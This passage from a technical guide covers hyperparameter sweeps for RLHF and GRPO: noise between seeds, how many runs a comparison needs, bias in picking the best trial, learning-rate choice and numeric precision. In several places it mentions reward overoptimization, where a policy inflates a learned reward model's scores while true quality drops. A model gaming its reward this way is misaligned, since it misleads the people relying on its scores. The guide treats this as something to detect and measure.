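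The remaining plans save compute but give weaker evidence. With a single seed, the ranking of combinations may be due to luck, and the number of seeds needed for a fair comparison depends on how much runs with the same settings differ. Choosing the learning rate before β assumes that the best learning rate is the same for every β, which is doubtful because both affect how far the policy moves.

Tuning on a smaller policy can reduce the compute further. In *Efficient Hyperparameter Optimization for LLM Reinforcement Learning*, which used verifiable rewards, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) processed tokens about 17 times as fast with a small model as with the 7-billion-parameter model they wanted to tune. At that ratio, the whole grid would take about 2,000 GPU-hours, but the results help only if the best settings carry over to the larger model.

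Any of these budgets needs a reserve for failed runs. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, failed attempts increased the compute used for reinforcement learning by 46%, from 1,697 to 2,472 GPU-hours. The reported experiments in *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) took about 1,850 GPU-hours, but the whole project took 4,500.

### Why trials can't share their rollouts

In supervised training, every trial reads the same examples, so trials can share much of the work. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (Chen, Villar and Hayou, 2026) reports a test of five learning rates on a fixed dataset, using about half the GPU-hours of one full run. The trials trained only part of the network and reused the frozen part's outputs.

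All 20 combinations in the example start from the same policy, so they could share the first round of rollouts. After one update the policies differ, and each needs answers it has generated itself.

In principle, importance ratios can correct for answers that another policy wrote, but the correction for a whole answer is the product of its token ratios, which varies enormously. If the logarithms of the ratios are independent with a standard deviation of 0.1, their sum over 1,000 tokens has a standard deviation of 3.2. An answer one standard deviation above the median then counts 24 times as much as the median answer, so a handful of answers would determine the update. Clipping the ratios prevents this but discards much of the gradient.

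A bad learning rate does some of its damage through the answers the policy goes on to write. A trial that trains on another run's answers would therefore miss part of what the sweep is meant to measure, even with a perfect correction.

Reuse works better within a run. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) trains again on some earlier rollouts, so it generates fewer tokens for the same amount of training. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) gives the policy the opening of an old correct solution and has it write the rest. Several trials could probably share these openings, but each would still have to generate and score its own continuations.

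### Predicting the end of a run from its first half

Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours on a method for judging a recipe before its run is over. They fit this curve to each run:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R(C) is the pass rate after C GPU-hours, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is the asymptote, the pass rate that the run approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. The curve is S-shaped, or sigmoid, when plotted against the logarithm of compute.

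The data come from 1,000 held-out mathematics problems, which the policy answers 16 times each after every 100 training steps, with the answers scored automatically. The fit leaves out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours, about one pass through the training problems, because the early rise follows a different pattern. A grid search tries values of A from 0.45 to 0.80 in steps of 0.005 and 100 values of C_mid, fits B for each pair and keeps the combination with the smallest squared error. The more familiar power law did worse. Fitted to the first half of the longest run, it predicted that the policy would eventually solve every problem, while the sigmoid gave an asymptote of 0.645, close to where the run levelled off.

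Khatri and colleagues first tested single design choices, mostly on an 8-billion-parameter model, using 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours per test. They then combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL and ran it for 16,000 GPU-hours, along with variants that each undid one choice. They fitted the curve on the first 8,000 GPU-hours and checked it on the rest. Finally, they trained for up to 100,000 GPU-hours, fitting the curve on the first 50,000. The predictions held in both later stages. Across three repeats of ScaleRL, A varied by up to 0.015, so they treat differences of less than 0.02 as noise.

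The check is easier to pass than the doubling of compute suggests. With ScaleRL's fitted values (C_mid = 2,542 and B = 1.92), a run has made 90% of its total gain by 8,000 GPU-hours and 97% by 16,000. In the longest run, the share rises from 93% to 98%. Both tests therefore covered a stretch where the curve was already nearly flat, so they provide little evidence about predictions made earlier in a run.

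Other work suggests that those are much harder. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained models on chess puzzles with verifiable rewards and concluded that reliably estimating a run's ceiling requires a run long enough to level off. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted both the sigmoid and a straight line in the logarithm of compute to 200 steps of GRPO with verifiable rewards, and both matched the data almost perfectly. When the runs continued to step 350, the one trained on mathematics followed the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code flattened as the sigmoid predicted. Both curves were less reliable on coding and planning tests than on mathematics.

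This method fails when runs are unstable. Khatri and colleagues' baseline broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, once more than 10% of answers were hitting the length limit, and a curve fitted before then would predict a plateau that the run never reached. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses the best score before the collapse instead. That overstates the performance of unstable runs, because the maximum of a noisy series is partly luck.

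None of this evidence involves a learned reward, where the method has a more basic problem. True quality falls under overoptimization, and a curve that only rises towards an asymptote can't capture that decline. If the curve were fitted to the reward model's scores, it would predict those scores rather than true quality.

In the 60-run example, curve fitting would also have too little data. Yan and colleagues' run levelled off by about step 600, so testing every 100 steps would give six points to estimate A, B and C_mid. Khatri and colleagues discard roughly the first 1,000 steps of theirs. The method is more useful for deciding whether to extend a long, stable run, where trusting the fit could save 8,000 of 16,000 GPU-hours.

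### Stopping weak trials early

Early stopping can work with less informative data than curve fitting, because it only has to rank the trials. *Automatic Configuration of LLM Post-Training Pipelines* (2026) tries BOHB on runs of 25% to 100% of full length. BOHB is a search method that combines halving with a statistical model of which settings look promising. When Chen, Xiao and colleagues used it with verifiable rewards, the average length of a trial on a 7-billion-parameter model fell from 8.8 hours to 2.2. In *LLMZero* (2026), an AI agent checked the training curves every 15 minutes and stopped 62% of trials, saving an estimated 40% to 60% of GPU time. Those savings don't measure how many of the stopped trials would have recovered.

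Halving can drop the eventual winner. Khatri and colleagues trained one run with a limit of about 14,000 tokens per answer and another with a limit of 32,000. The second run has the higher fitted asymptote, 0.645 against 0.610. At 4,000 GPU-hours, however, it has made only 12% of its total gain, while the first has made 70%. Unless the second run started far ahead, a rule that compares current scores would stop it. Their curves for different batch sizes cross in the same way.

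In a sweep over learning rate and β, early ranking probably favours aggressive settings. A high learning rate and a weak KL penalty (low β) both let the reward rise quickly, so trials with these settings tend to lead a quarter of the way through. Ranking trials by held-out quality instead of training reward and running one slow, stable candidate to the end regardless of its early rank both help.

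Stopping broken runs is safer than stopping runs that are merely behind. Chen, Xiao and colleagues end a trial if, for five steps in a row, the KL divergence grows by more than 15% per step, the reward falls by more than 10% per step, or the reward stays at zero. With the same 48-hour budget, the search reached 88.2% accuracy on school arithmetic with these rules and 86.4% without them, a gap small enough that a lucky draw of settings could explain it.

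The KL rule needs care at the start of a run, when the divergence is close to zero and even a small increase is large in relative terms. If the divergence rises by the same amount at every step, it grows by 100% at the second step, 50% at the third and still 20% at the sixth. If the rule applied from the first step, it would stop a healthy run after six steps.

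## Measuring run-to-run variation before comparing settings

The number of seeds a sweep needs depends on how much runs with identical settings differ, so this variation is worth measuring before the sweep starts.

### Three sources of noise

The training seed fixes a run's random choices. In *WinDOM* (2026), which trains a model to locate items on a screen, the seed selects 8,000 training prompts, sets their order and controls the sampling of rollouts. Three GRPO runs with different seeds ended 0.4 to 0.9 points apart, depending on the test. The standard deviation of final scores across several runs with the same settings and different seeds measures this noise. The WinDOM runs all started from one checkpoint, which is the right design for comparing reinforcement learning settings but leaves out any variation from the earlier supervised training.

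Evaluation also adds noise, because the trained model samples its answers and so the same weights score differently each time. Evaluating one checkpoint repeatedly with new sampling seeds isolates this noise. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026), which trains on pass/fail rewards, reports standard deviations between repeated evaluations of 0.5 to 1.3 points for its 14- and 32-billion-parameter models, but 4.2 to 5.6 points for its 4-billion-parameter model. The noise measured for one model and test is therefore a poor guide to the noise for another.

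The third source is hardware and inference code, which can make results differ even when every seed is the same. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order can depend on the hardware and on how many requests the software processes together. When two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digits can change which one the model picks, and therefore all the text that follows. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on 500 software issues. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the likeliest token, scores still had standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points, no lower than at the usual temperatures. This noise can be measured by repeating a run or an evaluation with every seed unchanged, first on the same machine and then on another.

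The same effect occurs in training, where one changed token can alter a rollout, its reward and every update after it. In *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, Sahu and Pandey (2026) trained a screen-operating agent using rewards and corrections from an AI judge. They combined different draws of training data with different seeds. The seed explained at most 10% of the variance. Most of the rest came from the data draw and from differences between runs that should have been identical.

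Independent sources add up as variances. If σ_T is the standard deviation from training, σ_E the standard deviation from evaluation and m the number of evaluations per checkpoint, the standard deviation σ between the final scores is given by

$$\sigma^2 = \sigma_T^2 + \frac{\sigma_E^2}{m}$$

Suppose runs evaluated once each have a σ of 2.0 points, and repeated evaluations of one checkpoint have a σ_E of 1.6. The standard deviation due to training is then √(4 − 2.56) = 1.2 points. Averaging eight evaluations per checkpoint lowers σ to 1.33 without more training. Non-determinism adds to both the training and the evaluation variation. Separating its effect from that of the seed is useful for debugging, but differences between settings have to be judged against the total variation.

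### Published gains under repeated evaluation

Evaluation noise is large enough to explain some published improvements. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated nine reasoning models 20 times each on mathematics tests, changing only the sampling seed. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so a single answer moves the score by 3.3 points. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The 15 is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, because a score on 30 independent pass/fail answers can't have a standard deviation above 9.1 points, and the largest in their AIME 2024 results is 8.9.

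Hochlehnert and colleagues then tested published models with one software setup, using ten seeds for the smallest tests. Reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model had produced the three Open-RS models, with reported gains of 10 to 15 points. Under the standard setup, they scored 28.9, 31.3 and 29.7 on AIME 2024, while the original model scored 28.7. DeepScaleR, trained from the same model, still clearly improved on it, scoring 37.0.

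A single evaluation of the starting model has a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so its ten-seed average has a standard error of 4.8/√10 = 1.5 points. The two results differ because DeepScaleR's lead of 8.3 points is 3.2 times the standard error of the difference, while the best Open-RS model's lead of 2.6 points is only 0.9 times its standard error. Some gains were much clearer. Oat-Zero, trained from a 7-billion-parameter base model, scored 79.4 on a 500-problem test where the base model scored 64.3, and both standard deviations were 0.5 or less.

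These repeats measure only evaluation noise, because each published model came from one training run. DeepScaleR's result is good evidence that this checkpoint improved, but another run of the same recipe might do better or worse.

The same model's average score over seeds on AIME 2024 also differed by up to 8 points across five computing clusters. Part of that gap is probably sampling noise. If single evaluations have a standard deviation of 6 points, the highest and lowest ten-seed averages from five identical clusters would typically differ by about 4 points. Evaluating every trial in a sweep on the same hardware and software removes the differences caused by the cluster.

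Repeated evaluation can't make up for too few questions. When accuracy is near 50%, *What Broke & Why* puts the 95% margin at ±16 points for 36 questions and ±4.4 for 500. Testing every setting on the same questions cancels much of this error when comparing them. The rest of the evaluation procedure should also stay the same. The book describes two evaluations of one search agent, both with 500 questions per dataset, in which it averaged 30.8% and 23.1%. The agent ranked first in both, but the cause of the difference is unresolved.

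### How much repeated training runs differ

Most studies that repeat training with different seeds use tasks whose answers a program can check. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), *QLPO* (2026) and *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) trained models on mathematics. *SD-Search* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a model that uses a search engine, and rewarded word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The table gives the spread between seeds, in percentage points, for these and three other studies. Where a study compares its own method with plain GRPO, the figures are for GRPO, except in *SD-Search*.

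| Study | Task | Seeds | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | search, 3B policy | 5 | standard deviation 0.8 on the average of seven tests, 2.6 on a 125-question test |
| *The Illusion of Diversity* | mathematics | 3 | standard deviation 0.46 (1.5B), 0.44 (7B) on the average of six tests |
| *QLPO* | mathematics | 3 | standard deviation 0.7 (3B), 0.5 (7B) on the average of five tests |
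| *Correctness vs Efficiency* | programming | 3 | standard deviation 0.7 to 1.0 (7B), below 0.5 (32B) |
| *Bringing Value Models Back* | mathematics | 3 | range 0.7 on the average of six tests, 2.3 on AIME 2024 |
| *WinDOM* | locating screen items | 3 | range 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Khatri and colleagues | mathematics, 8B policy | 3 | fitted asymptote within 1.5 |

Averages over several tests have standard deviations of about 0.4 to 0.8 points, while single small tests vary several times as much. These figures come from recipes that already worked, so an aggressive setting in a sweep may well be noisier. The noise also depends on the metric. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, QLPO's accuracy was only 0.3 points above GRPO's, which is within the noise, but QLPO shortened answers by about 2,500 tokens, more than twice the standard deviation of GRPO's answer length.

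When runs either work or fail, a standard deviation is a poor summary, and the share of failed runs needs reporting along with the average. In one of Sahu and Pandey's tests, agents trained with five different seeds made the right click in 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76% of cases. The mean was 53%, but no run came within 20 points of it. In their hardest case, they estimate that about 30% of runs fail. At that rate, a set of three runs has a 34% chance of including no failures.

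Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, found much larger variation than the table shows, but in supervised fine-tuning. They trained a model to reason in Greek three times, with different seeds, and the runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. They estimated that training variation was roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points, but that ratio is uncertain because, with three runs, the 95% interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. The seed test did not cover the paper's later reinforcement learning stage, and in Ma and colleagues' comparison, the method that relied on supervised training varied slightly less between seeds than the two reinforcement learning methods. The Greek result is therefore no basis for estimating the noise in an RLHF run.

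Repeated-seed results with a learned reward model are scarce. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) uses three seeds with PPO and a learned reward, but compares the runs on stability measures, such as KL divergence and entropy, instead of the quality of the final answers. *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (2026) trained an image generator on PickScore, a learned model of human preferences. Across three seeds, the standard deviation was at most 0.05 on scores near 23. Because PickScore was also the training reward, the small spread shows only that training raised it consistently.

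In RLHF, the reward model also adds variation that an exact check doesn't. Training it with another seed changes the scores the policy learns from, so a full repeat has to include retraining the reward model. Anyone tuning against a learned reward therefore needs to run their own repeats rather than rely on the figures in the table.

### How many runs each setting needs

The number of runs depends on σ and on δ, the smallest difference worth detecting. An average of n runs has a standard error of σ/√n, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). To detect a true difference of δ with 80% probability, while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, δ must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 times that standard error. Solving for n gives

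$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

If σ is 2 points, detecting a 3-point difference takes 15.7 × 4 / 9, or about 7, runs per setting. Detecting a 1-point difference takes about 63. Running each of the 20 combinations in the earlier grid 7 times would take 140 runs and about 80,000 GPU-hours.

Reducing the noise often takes less compute than adding runs, because the number of runs needed is proportional to σ². Averaging eight evaluations per checkpoint, as in the example above, lowers σ from 2 to 1.33 and the number of runs needed to detect a 1-point difference from 63 to 28. In an example from *What Broke & Why*, a configuration with about a third of the standard deviation needed about 6 seeds instead of 56.

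The formula also gives the smallest difference that a given number of runs can reliably detect. With three runs per setting, that is about 2.3σ, or 4.6 points if σ is 2 and 1.1 points if σ is 0.5. Three runs may therefore be enough for an average over a broad set of tests but far too few for AIME alone.

The formula treats σ as known, so adding a run or two is safer when n is small. Estimating σ is harder. With three runs, the 95% interval for σ extends from about 0.5 to 6.3 times the estimate. If a sweep has three seeds for each of 20 settings, averaging the 20 variances and taking the square root narrows the interval to about 0.8 to 1.3 times the estimate. This assumes that all settings are about equally noisy, so settings with failed runs need separate treatment.

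When two settings share seeds, it is safer to plan for as many runs as independent seeds would need. Sharing seeds can reduce the noise in a comparison, but not reliably, because the runs may start from the same prompts but soon generate different answers. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, the new method beat GRPO by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 points on three shared seeds with a 7-billion-parameter policy. Those gains have a standard deviation of 0.26, compared with about 0.59 expected from independent runs. In *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026), which also used verifiable rewards, the differences from GRPO were −0.1, 1.0 and −0.5 points. Their standard deviation is 0.78, higher than the 0.61 expected from independent runs.

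### Why the best trial looks better than it is

Suppose that 20 settings are equally good, with a true score of 50 and a run-to-run standard deviation of 2, and that each gets one run. The highest of 20 normally distributed scores is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 53.7. The apparent gain of 3.7 points is entirely due to chance, and it grows with the number of settings, from 3.1 points with 10 to 4.6 with 60.

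Rerunning the winner with new seeds corrects this, because the new scores weren't used to choose it. They will average about 50. This average should exclude the original winning score, since averaging 53.7 with two new scores of 50 gives 51.2, which is still too high. The same rule applies to the cheaper plan from the cost table, which gives every combination one run and the best four two more. Picking the best of those four by the average of their two new runs introduces a smaller bias of the same kind, about 1.5 points if all four are equal. An unbiased final figure requires another set of runs for the chosen setting.

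Real differences between settings reduce the problem but don't remove it. If the true scores have a standard deviation of τ across settings, and both they and the noise are normally distributed, the expected share of the winner's lead that is real is

$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With τ = 1 and σ = 2, the share is 20%. The highest-scoring of 20 trials then appears 4.2 points better than the average setting, but its real advantage is about 0.8 points. The truly best setting would be about 1.9 points better than average, so a single-seed sweep gets less than half of the available gain.

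The same thing can happen when someone reports one seed out of several. The main experiment in *When Correct Solutions Repeat* used the seed on which the new method led GRPO by 1.0 point in single-attempt accuracy, but GRPO was slightly ahead on the other two. In the same runs, with 256 attempts per problem, the new method's solve rate was 2.3 to 4.4 points higher than GRPO's on all three seeds.

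Choosing a checkpoint within a run also creates this bias. *What Broke & Why* describes a search agent's checkpoint that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on a later set of 500. Scoring the chosen checkpoint on questions that weren't used to choose it gives a fair estimate of its performance, but only new training runs can show whether its settings were better.

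## Choosing the learning rate

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the policy's weights. Most RLHF runs use the Adam optimizer or AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the weights slightly at each update. Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square, and changes the weight by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}}$$

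where η is the learning rate, m̂ the average gradient and v̂ the average squared gradient. (The full formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the gradient by ten, and therefore both m̂ and √v̂, so the step stays the same size. Rescaling the reward is no substitute for changing the learning rate, although it does change the relative weight of a KL penalty.

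With common settings, Adam's running average of gradients (m̂) covers about ten updates, while its running average of squared gradients (v̂) covers about a thousand. If gradients suddenly grow tenfold mid-run, the next steps can be several times too large until v̂ catches up. Clipping the gradient norm limits this effect.

Adam can also move the weights nearly as far on a batch with almost no useful signal as on an informative one. For a weight whose gradient always has the same sign, the ratio m̂/√v̂ is close to 1. If m̂ keeps 90% of its old value at each update and the gradients are pure noise, the ratio's typical size is √(0.1/1.9), or about 0.23. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues, 2026) reports typical sizes of 0.19 to 0.27 in GRPO runs with verifiable rewards, about what noise alone would produce.

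### Why the rates are so low

The same measurements help explain why full training with RLHF often uses learning rates near one millionth. Useful movement grows in proportion to the number of updates, while independent noise grows only with the square root of that number. Dividing the rate by ten and making ten times as many updates therefore gives the same useful movement with about a third of the noise.

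Supervised fine-tuning can use a higher learning rate than reinforcement learning, partly because its gradients are less noisy. Zhao and colleagues tuned both stages on the same models with AdamW. For Qwen3-1.7B, the best rate was 4e-5 in supervised fine-tuning and 1.41e-6 in GRPO, which is 28 times lower. For Qwen3-4B, it was 14 times lower in GRPO. A supervised batch contained about half a million tokens, and each token of the assistant's answers had its own target. A GRPO batch contained up to 3.1 million tokens but only 1,024 pass/fail scores. Reinforcement learning also has the feedback problem described earlier, because a bad update worsens the next batch of answers the model trains on.

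Small steps are enough because the policy already works when training starts. Qwen3-1.7B's weight matrices changed by an average of 0.07% of their size, and its accuracy on a 500-problem mathematics test rose from 51% to 78%. Part of that gain may have come from learning to finish within the 3,072-token limit.

The supervised and PPO learning rates were closer together in InstructGPT. OpenAI used 9.65e-6 for supervised fine-tuning of its 1.3- and 6-billion-parameter models and started its PPO sweep at 2.55e-6.

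### Sweeps with a learned reward

That PPO sweep remains unusual because OpenAI chose the checkpoints that human labelers rated highest. For the two smaller models, OpenAI tested learning rates from 2.55e-6 to 2.55e-5, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Every run above 8.05e-6 diverged unless gradients from ordinary pretraining text were mixed into the updates. With that mixture, the ratings depended less on the learning rate. For the 175-billion-parameter model, OpenAI had the resources to test only two rates, 2.55e-6 and 3.74e-6, so the sweep is weak evidence about the best rate at that size.

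Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, tested learning rates above and below 1.41e-5, the default in a widely used software library. They trained 1-billion-parameter policies to summarize Reddit posts and reply in dialogues, using PPO and their own method, KLQ, which fits estimates of future reward instead of maximizing a clipped objective. The default was a good choice for both methods on both tasks. The scores were noisy, but differences between rates remained after smoothing, and KLQ seemed somewhat less sensitive to the learning rate than PPO.

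These results contradict the lower rates in recent pipelines less than they seem to. Each run made about 1,560 updates, and the rate fell linearly. If it fell to zero, the learning rates summed to about 0.011, three to seven times the sum for Llama 2, although the starting rate was 14 times as high. Brown and colleagues also judged the rates by the training reward model's score on held-out prompts, minus the KL penalty. That measure can't show whether a higher rate leads to more overoptimization, which OpenAI's human ratings could.

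### Sweeps with verifiable rewards

Zhao and colleagues swept the learning rate separately for four starting models and two optimizers. Each run made 272 updates with 256 prompts and 4 answers per prompt, a constant rate and a β of 0.001. They doubled the rate between trials for their own 1.2-billion-parameter models, and changed it by a factor of √2 near the best value for the Qwen3 models. They chose the rate with the highest final accuracy on 4,500 held-out problems, then trained three seeds at that rate. The table gives the best rates in millionths.

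| Starting model | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2B, earlier training with AdamW | 2 | 4 |
| 1.2B, earlier training with Muon | 4 | 16 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.41 | 5.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.41 | 4 |

Muon is an optimizer that spreads each update more evenly over the directions in which a weight matrix can change. Zhao and colleagues scaled its steps to a similar size to AdamW's, but its best learning rates were still two to four times AdamW's. AdamW concentrated its changes in a few directions and produced more KL divergence at the same rate. When each optimizer used its own best rate, final accuracy differed by no more than the noise between seeds, so comparing them at one shared rate would have been unfair to one of them.

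Some setups tolerate a wider range of learning rates than others. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) trained on mathematics problems and lost accuracy as soon as the rate rose above 1e-6. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school arithmetic for 80 updates and did best at 1e-5. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (Gan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter web agent that succeeded in 49.1% of test episodes before reinforcement learning. All three used GRPO or a close variant.

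| Study | Lowest rate | Middle rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* | 1e-6: reference | 2e-6: 3.4 points lower | 3e-6: 11.1 points lower |
| *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* | 3e-6: 45.4% | 1e-5: 52.6% | 3e-5: 37.2% |
| Gan and colleagues | 3e-6: 52.7% | 1e-5: 33.3% | 2e-5: 0% |

The 11.1-point loss is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 0.3-point gain to a 22.4-point loss. In the arithmetic runs, a learning rate about three times too high led to a 15-point loss, compared with 7 points for a rate about three times too low, and the run with the low rate was still improving when it ended.

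Other setups tolerate much higher learning rates. In *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026) tested rates from 1e-6 to 8e-6 on a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, and higher rates made the reward rise faster. This doesn't show that 8e-6 would give the best final model.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* found that a learning rate above 1e-6 made PPO training less stable but the model more accurate. The paper still recommends small rates because they are steadier. Its PPO runs trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles whose answers can be checked exactly. The run with the lower rate may have needed more updates, and the advantage of the higher rate depends on which checkpoint someone keeps.

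### Recognizing a wrong rate

The following signs are most useful when several appear together.

| Measurement | Rate too low | Rate too high |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | rises slowly, still rising at the end | rises fast, then falls or collapses |
| KL from the reference model | stays close to zero | grows quickly, more drift for the same reward |
| Entropy | stays high | falls early |
| Gradient norm | little change | spikes, or drops to zero after a collapse |

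Entropy can show that the learning rate is too low before accuracy does. After 80 updates in the arithmetic runs, entropy was 0.516 at 3e-6 and 0.143 at the best rate, 1e-5. Since low entropy also accompanies successful learning, it is not a sign of trouble on its own. Falling entropy is more worrying when held-out accuracy isn't improving.

Adam rescales the gradient, so a large gradient norm doesn't mean that the weight updates are large. A norm of zero can mean that training has failed. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, describe runs in which the policy degenerated until every answer in every group was wrong, which made all advantages, and therefore the gradient, zero. A rounding mismatch caused this, but an excessive learning rate can lead to the same state.

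When the reward comes from a learned model, training reward can keep rising because the policy is overoptimizing that model, so it helps to plot reward against KL divergence. If two learning rates reach the same reward but one produces much more KL divergence, the run with less is usually the safer choice. In Zhao and colleagues' Qwen3 sweeps, runs with larger KL divergence generally did worse on six tests unrelated to the training task.

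A flat reward curve can have causes other than a low learning rate. Gan and colleagues varied the rate, KL coefficient, starting model and clip range over 18 runs, and none reliably improved the agent. The same code raised success by 22 points on tasks where sampled answers already succeeded more often than the policy's single most likely answer. Measuring the difference between these two success rates before a sweep takes little compute and can identify tasks where no learning rate will help.

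Reward can also collapse for reasons other than the learning rate. Nazemi and colleagues saw rewards collapse in BF16, a 16-bit number format, only when the generation software's compiler optimizations were on. Turning these off slowed each step by less than 2%.

### Warmup and decay

Warmup raises the learning rate gradually at the start of a run. One reason to use it is that Adam's first step is large. After one batch, m̂ is the gradient and v̂ is its square, so every weight with a nonzero gradient moves by the full learning rate, about four times the typical later step, in a direction set by a single batch. InstructGPT's learning rate started at a tenth of its final value, rose to that value over the first 10 of about 500 sampling rounds, and then stayed constant. Zhao and colleagues used no warmup and their runs still learned, so warmup is an easy precaution but not a requirement.

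The evidence for lowering the learning rate later in training comes mostly from runs that failed without it. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model with a trainable adapter was trained on mathematics with a constant learning rate. It improved until about step 200, then fell to almost zero reward by step 280. A cosine schedule, which lowers the rate along a smooth curve, prevented the collapse. The rate rose to its peak over the first tenth of the run and ended at 15% of the peak. But this schedule reduces the average rate to about 57% of the peak, so a lower constant rate might have worked too.

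Gan and colleagues found that with warmup followed by cosine decay, runs at moderate learning rates recovered from a dip instead of collapsing, but they did not reliably improve on the starting model. Decay can prevent collapse when the learning rate is somewhat too high, but it doesn't make that rate a good choice.

A fixed schedule requires knowing in advance how long the run will last. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) instead lower the rate when changes in answer length signal that instability is near. They found that gradient noise and the mismatch between generation and training software grow together during training, and that smaller updates suppress the mismatch. Answer length is a convenient signal because every pipeline can record it. In tasks that reward longer reasoning, though, answers may also grow when training is stable, so the rule needs testing on each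 task.

The results of a first sweep are easiest to interpret if each run uses a short warmup followed by a constant learning rate. If the best run is still unstable near its end, it is worth comparing learning rate decay with a lower constant rate.

### A separate rate for the value model

PPO's value model usually needs a higher learning rate than the policy. Its task is ordinary regression, and an error in its weights doesn't directly change the answers in the next batch. But a value model that learns too slowly gives the policy poor advantage estimates.

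*Turn-PPO* (2025), which trains agents over several turns, found that the value model's learning rate had to be about 5 to 10 times the policy's, or training could stagnate or diverge. It used 1e-5 for the value model and 1e-6 for the policy. *T1* (2026), which trains an agent to work in a computer terminal, used 1.5e-5 and 1e-6. In its test runs on a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the ratio from 10 to 20 improved the value model's explained variance from −39 to 0.11. Explained variance is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average outcome, and negative for worse ones. At −39, the predictions added far more noise to the advantages than they removed.

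InstructGPT's ratio of value-model to policy learning rate was much smaller. For the two smaller policies, OpenAI trained the value model at 9e-6, about 1 to 3.5 times the policy learning rates at which runs without pretraining text didn't diverge. OpenAI initialized the value model from the reward model, which was already trained to score answers. Pipelines that use an automatic check instead of a reward model have no such starting point, which may be one reason their ratios are larger.

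Another remedy is to train the value model alone before the policy changes. *EVPO* (2026) did this for 200 steps on two puzzle games, and PPO improved on both. Replacing the value model's predictions with the batch's average outcome for the first 25 or 50 steps also improved the policy, which suggests that inaccurate early predictions were the problem.

Early training matters more if the policy and value model share weights, because the value model's gradients also change the policy. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), which scored answers for correctness, used a warmup that trained the shared weights at a tenth of the learning rate of the value model's own layers. Without the warmup, a 7-billion-parameter model scored about 9 points lower on a question-answering test. For a separate, newly initialized value model, ten times the policy's learning rate is a reasonable start, provided the value model's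 explained variance becomes positive before the policy begins to train.

### Updates that rounding removes

At learning rates near 1e-6, the number format affects how much the policy learns. BF16 stores only two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.025, the median weight size in Nazemi and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00012 apart. Training software usually keeps a master copy of the weights in the more precise FP32 format and rounds it to BF16 to generate answers and compute gradients. A rounded weight changes only after its master copy has moved by half the spacing, or about 0.00006. At a learning rate of 1e-6, that takes about 60 updates, even if each one moves the weight by the full 1e-6 in the same direction.

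After the first four updates, 1.2% of the BF16 weights had changed, compared with 9.2% in FP16, another 16-bit format with finer spacing between values. In Gao and Gao's runs, the policy that generated the answers lagged 50 to 150 updates behind the master weights. Learning rate decay lengthens this lag because smaller updates move the master weights more slowly towards the next BF16 value.

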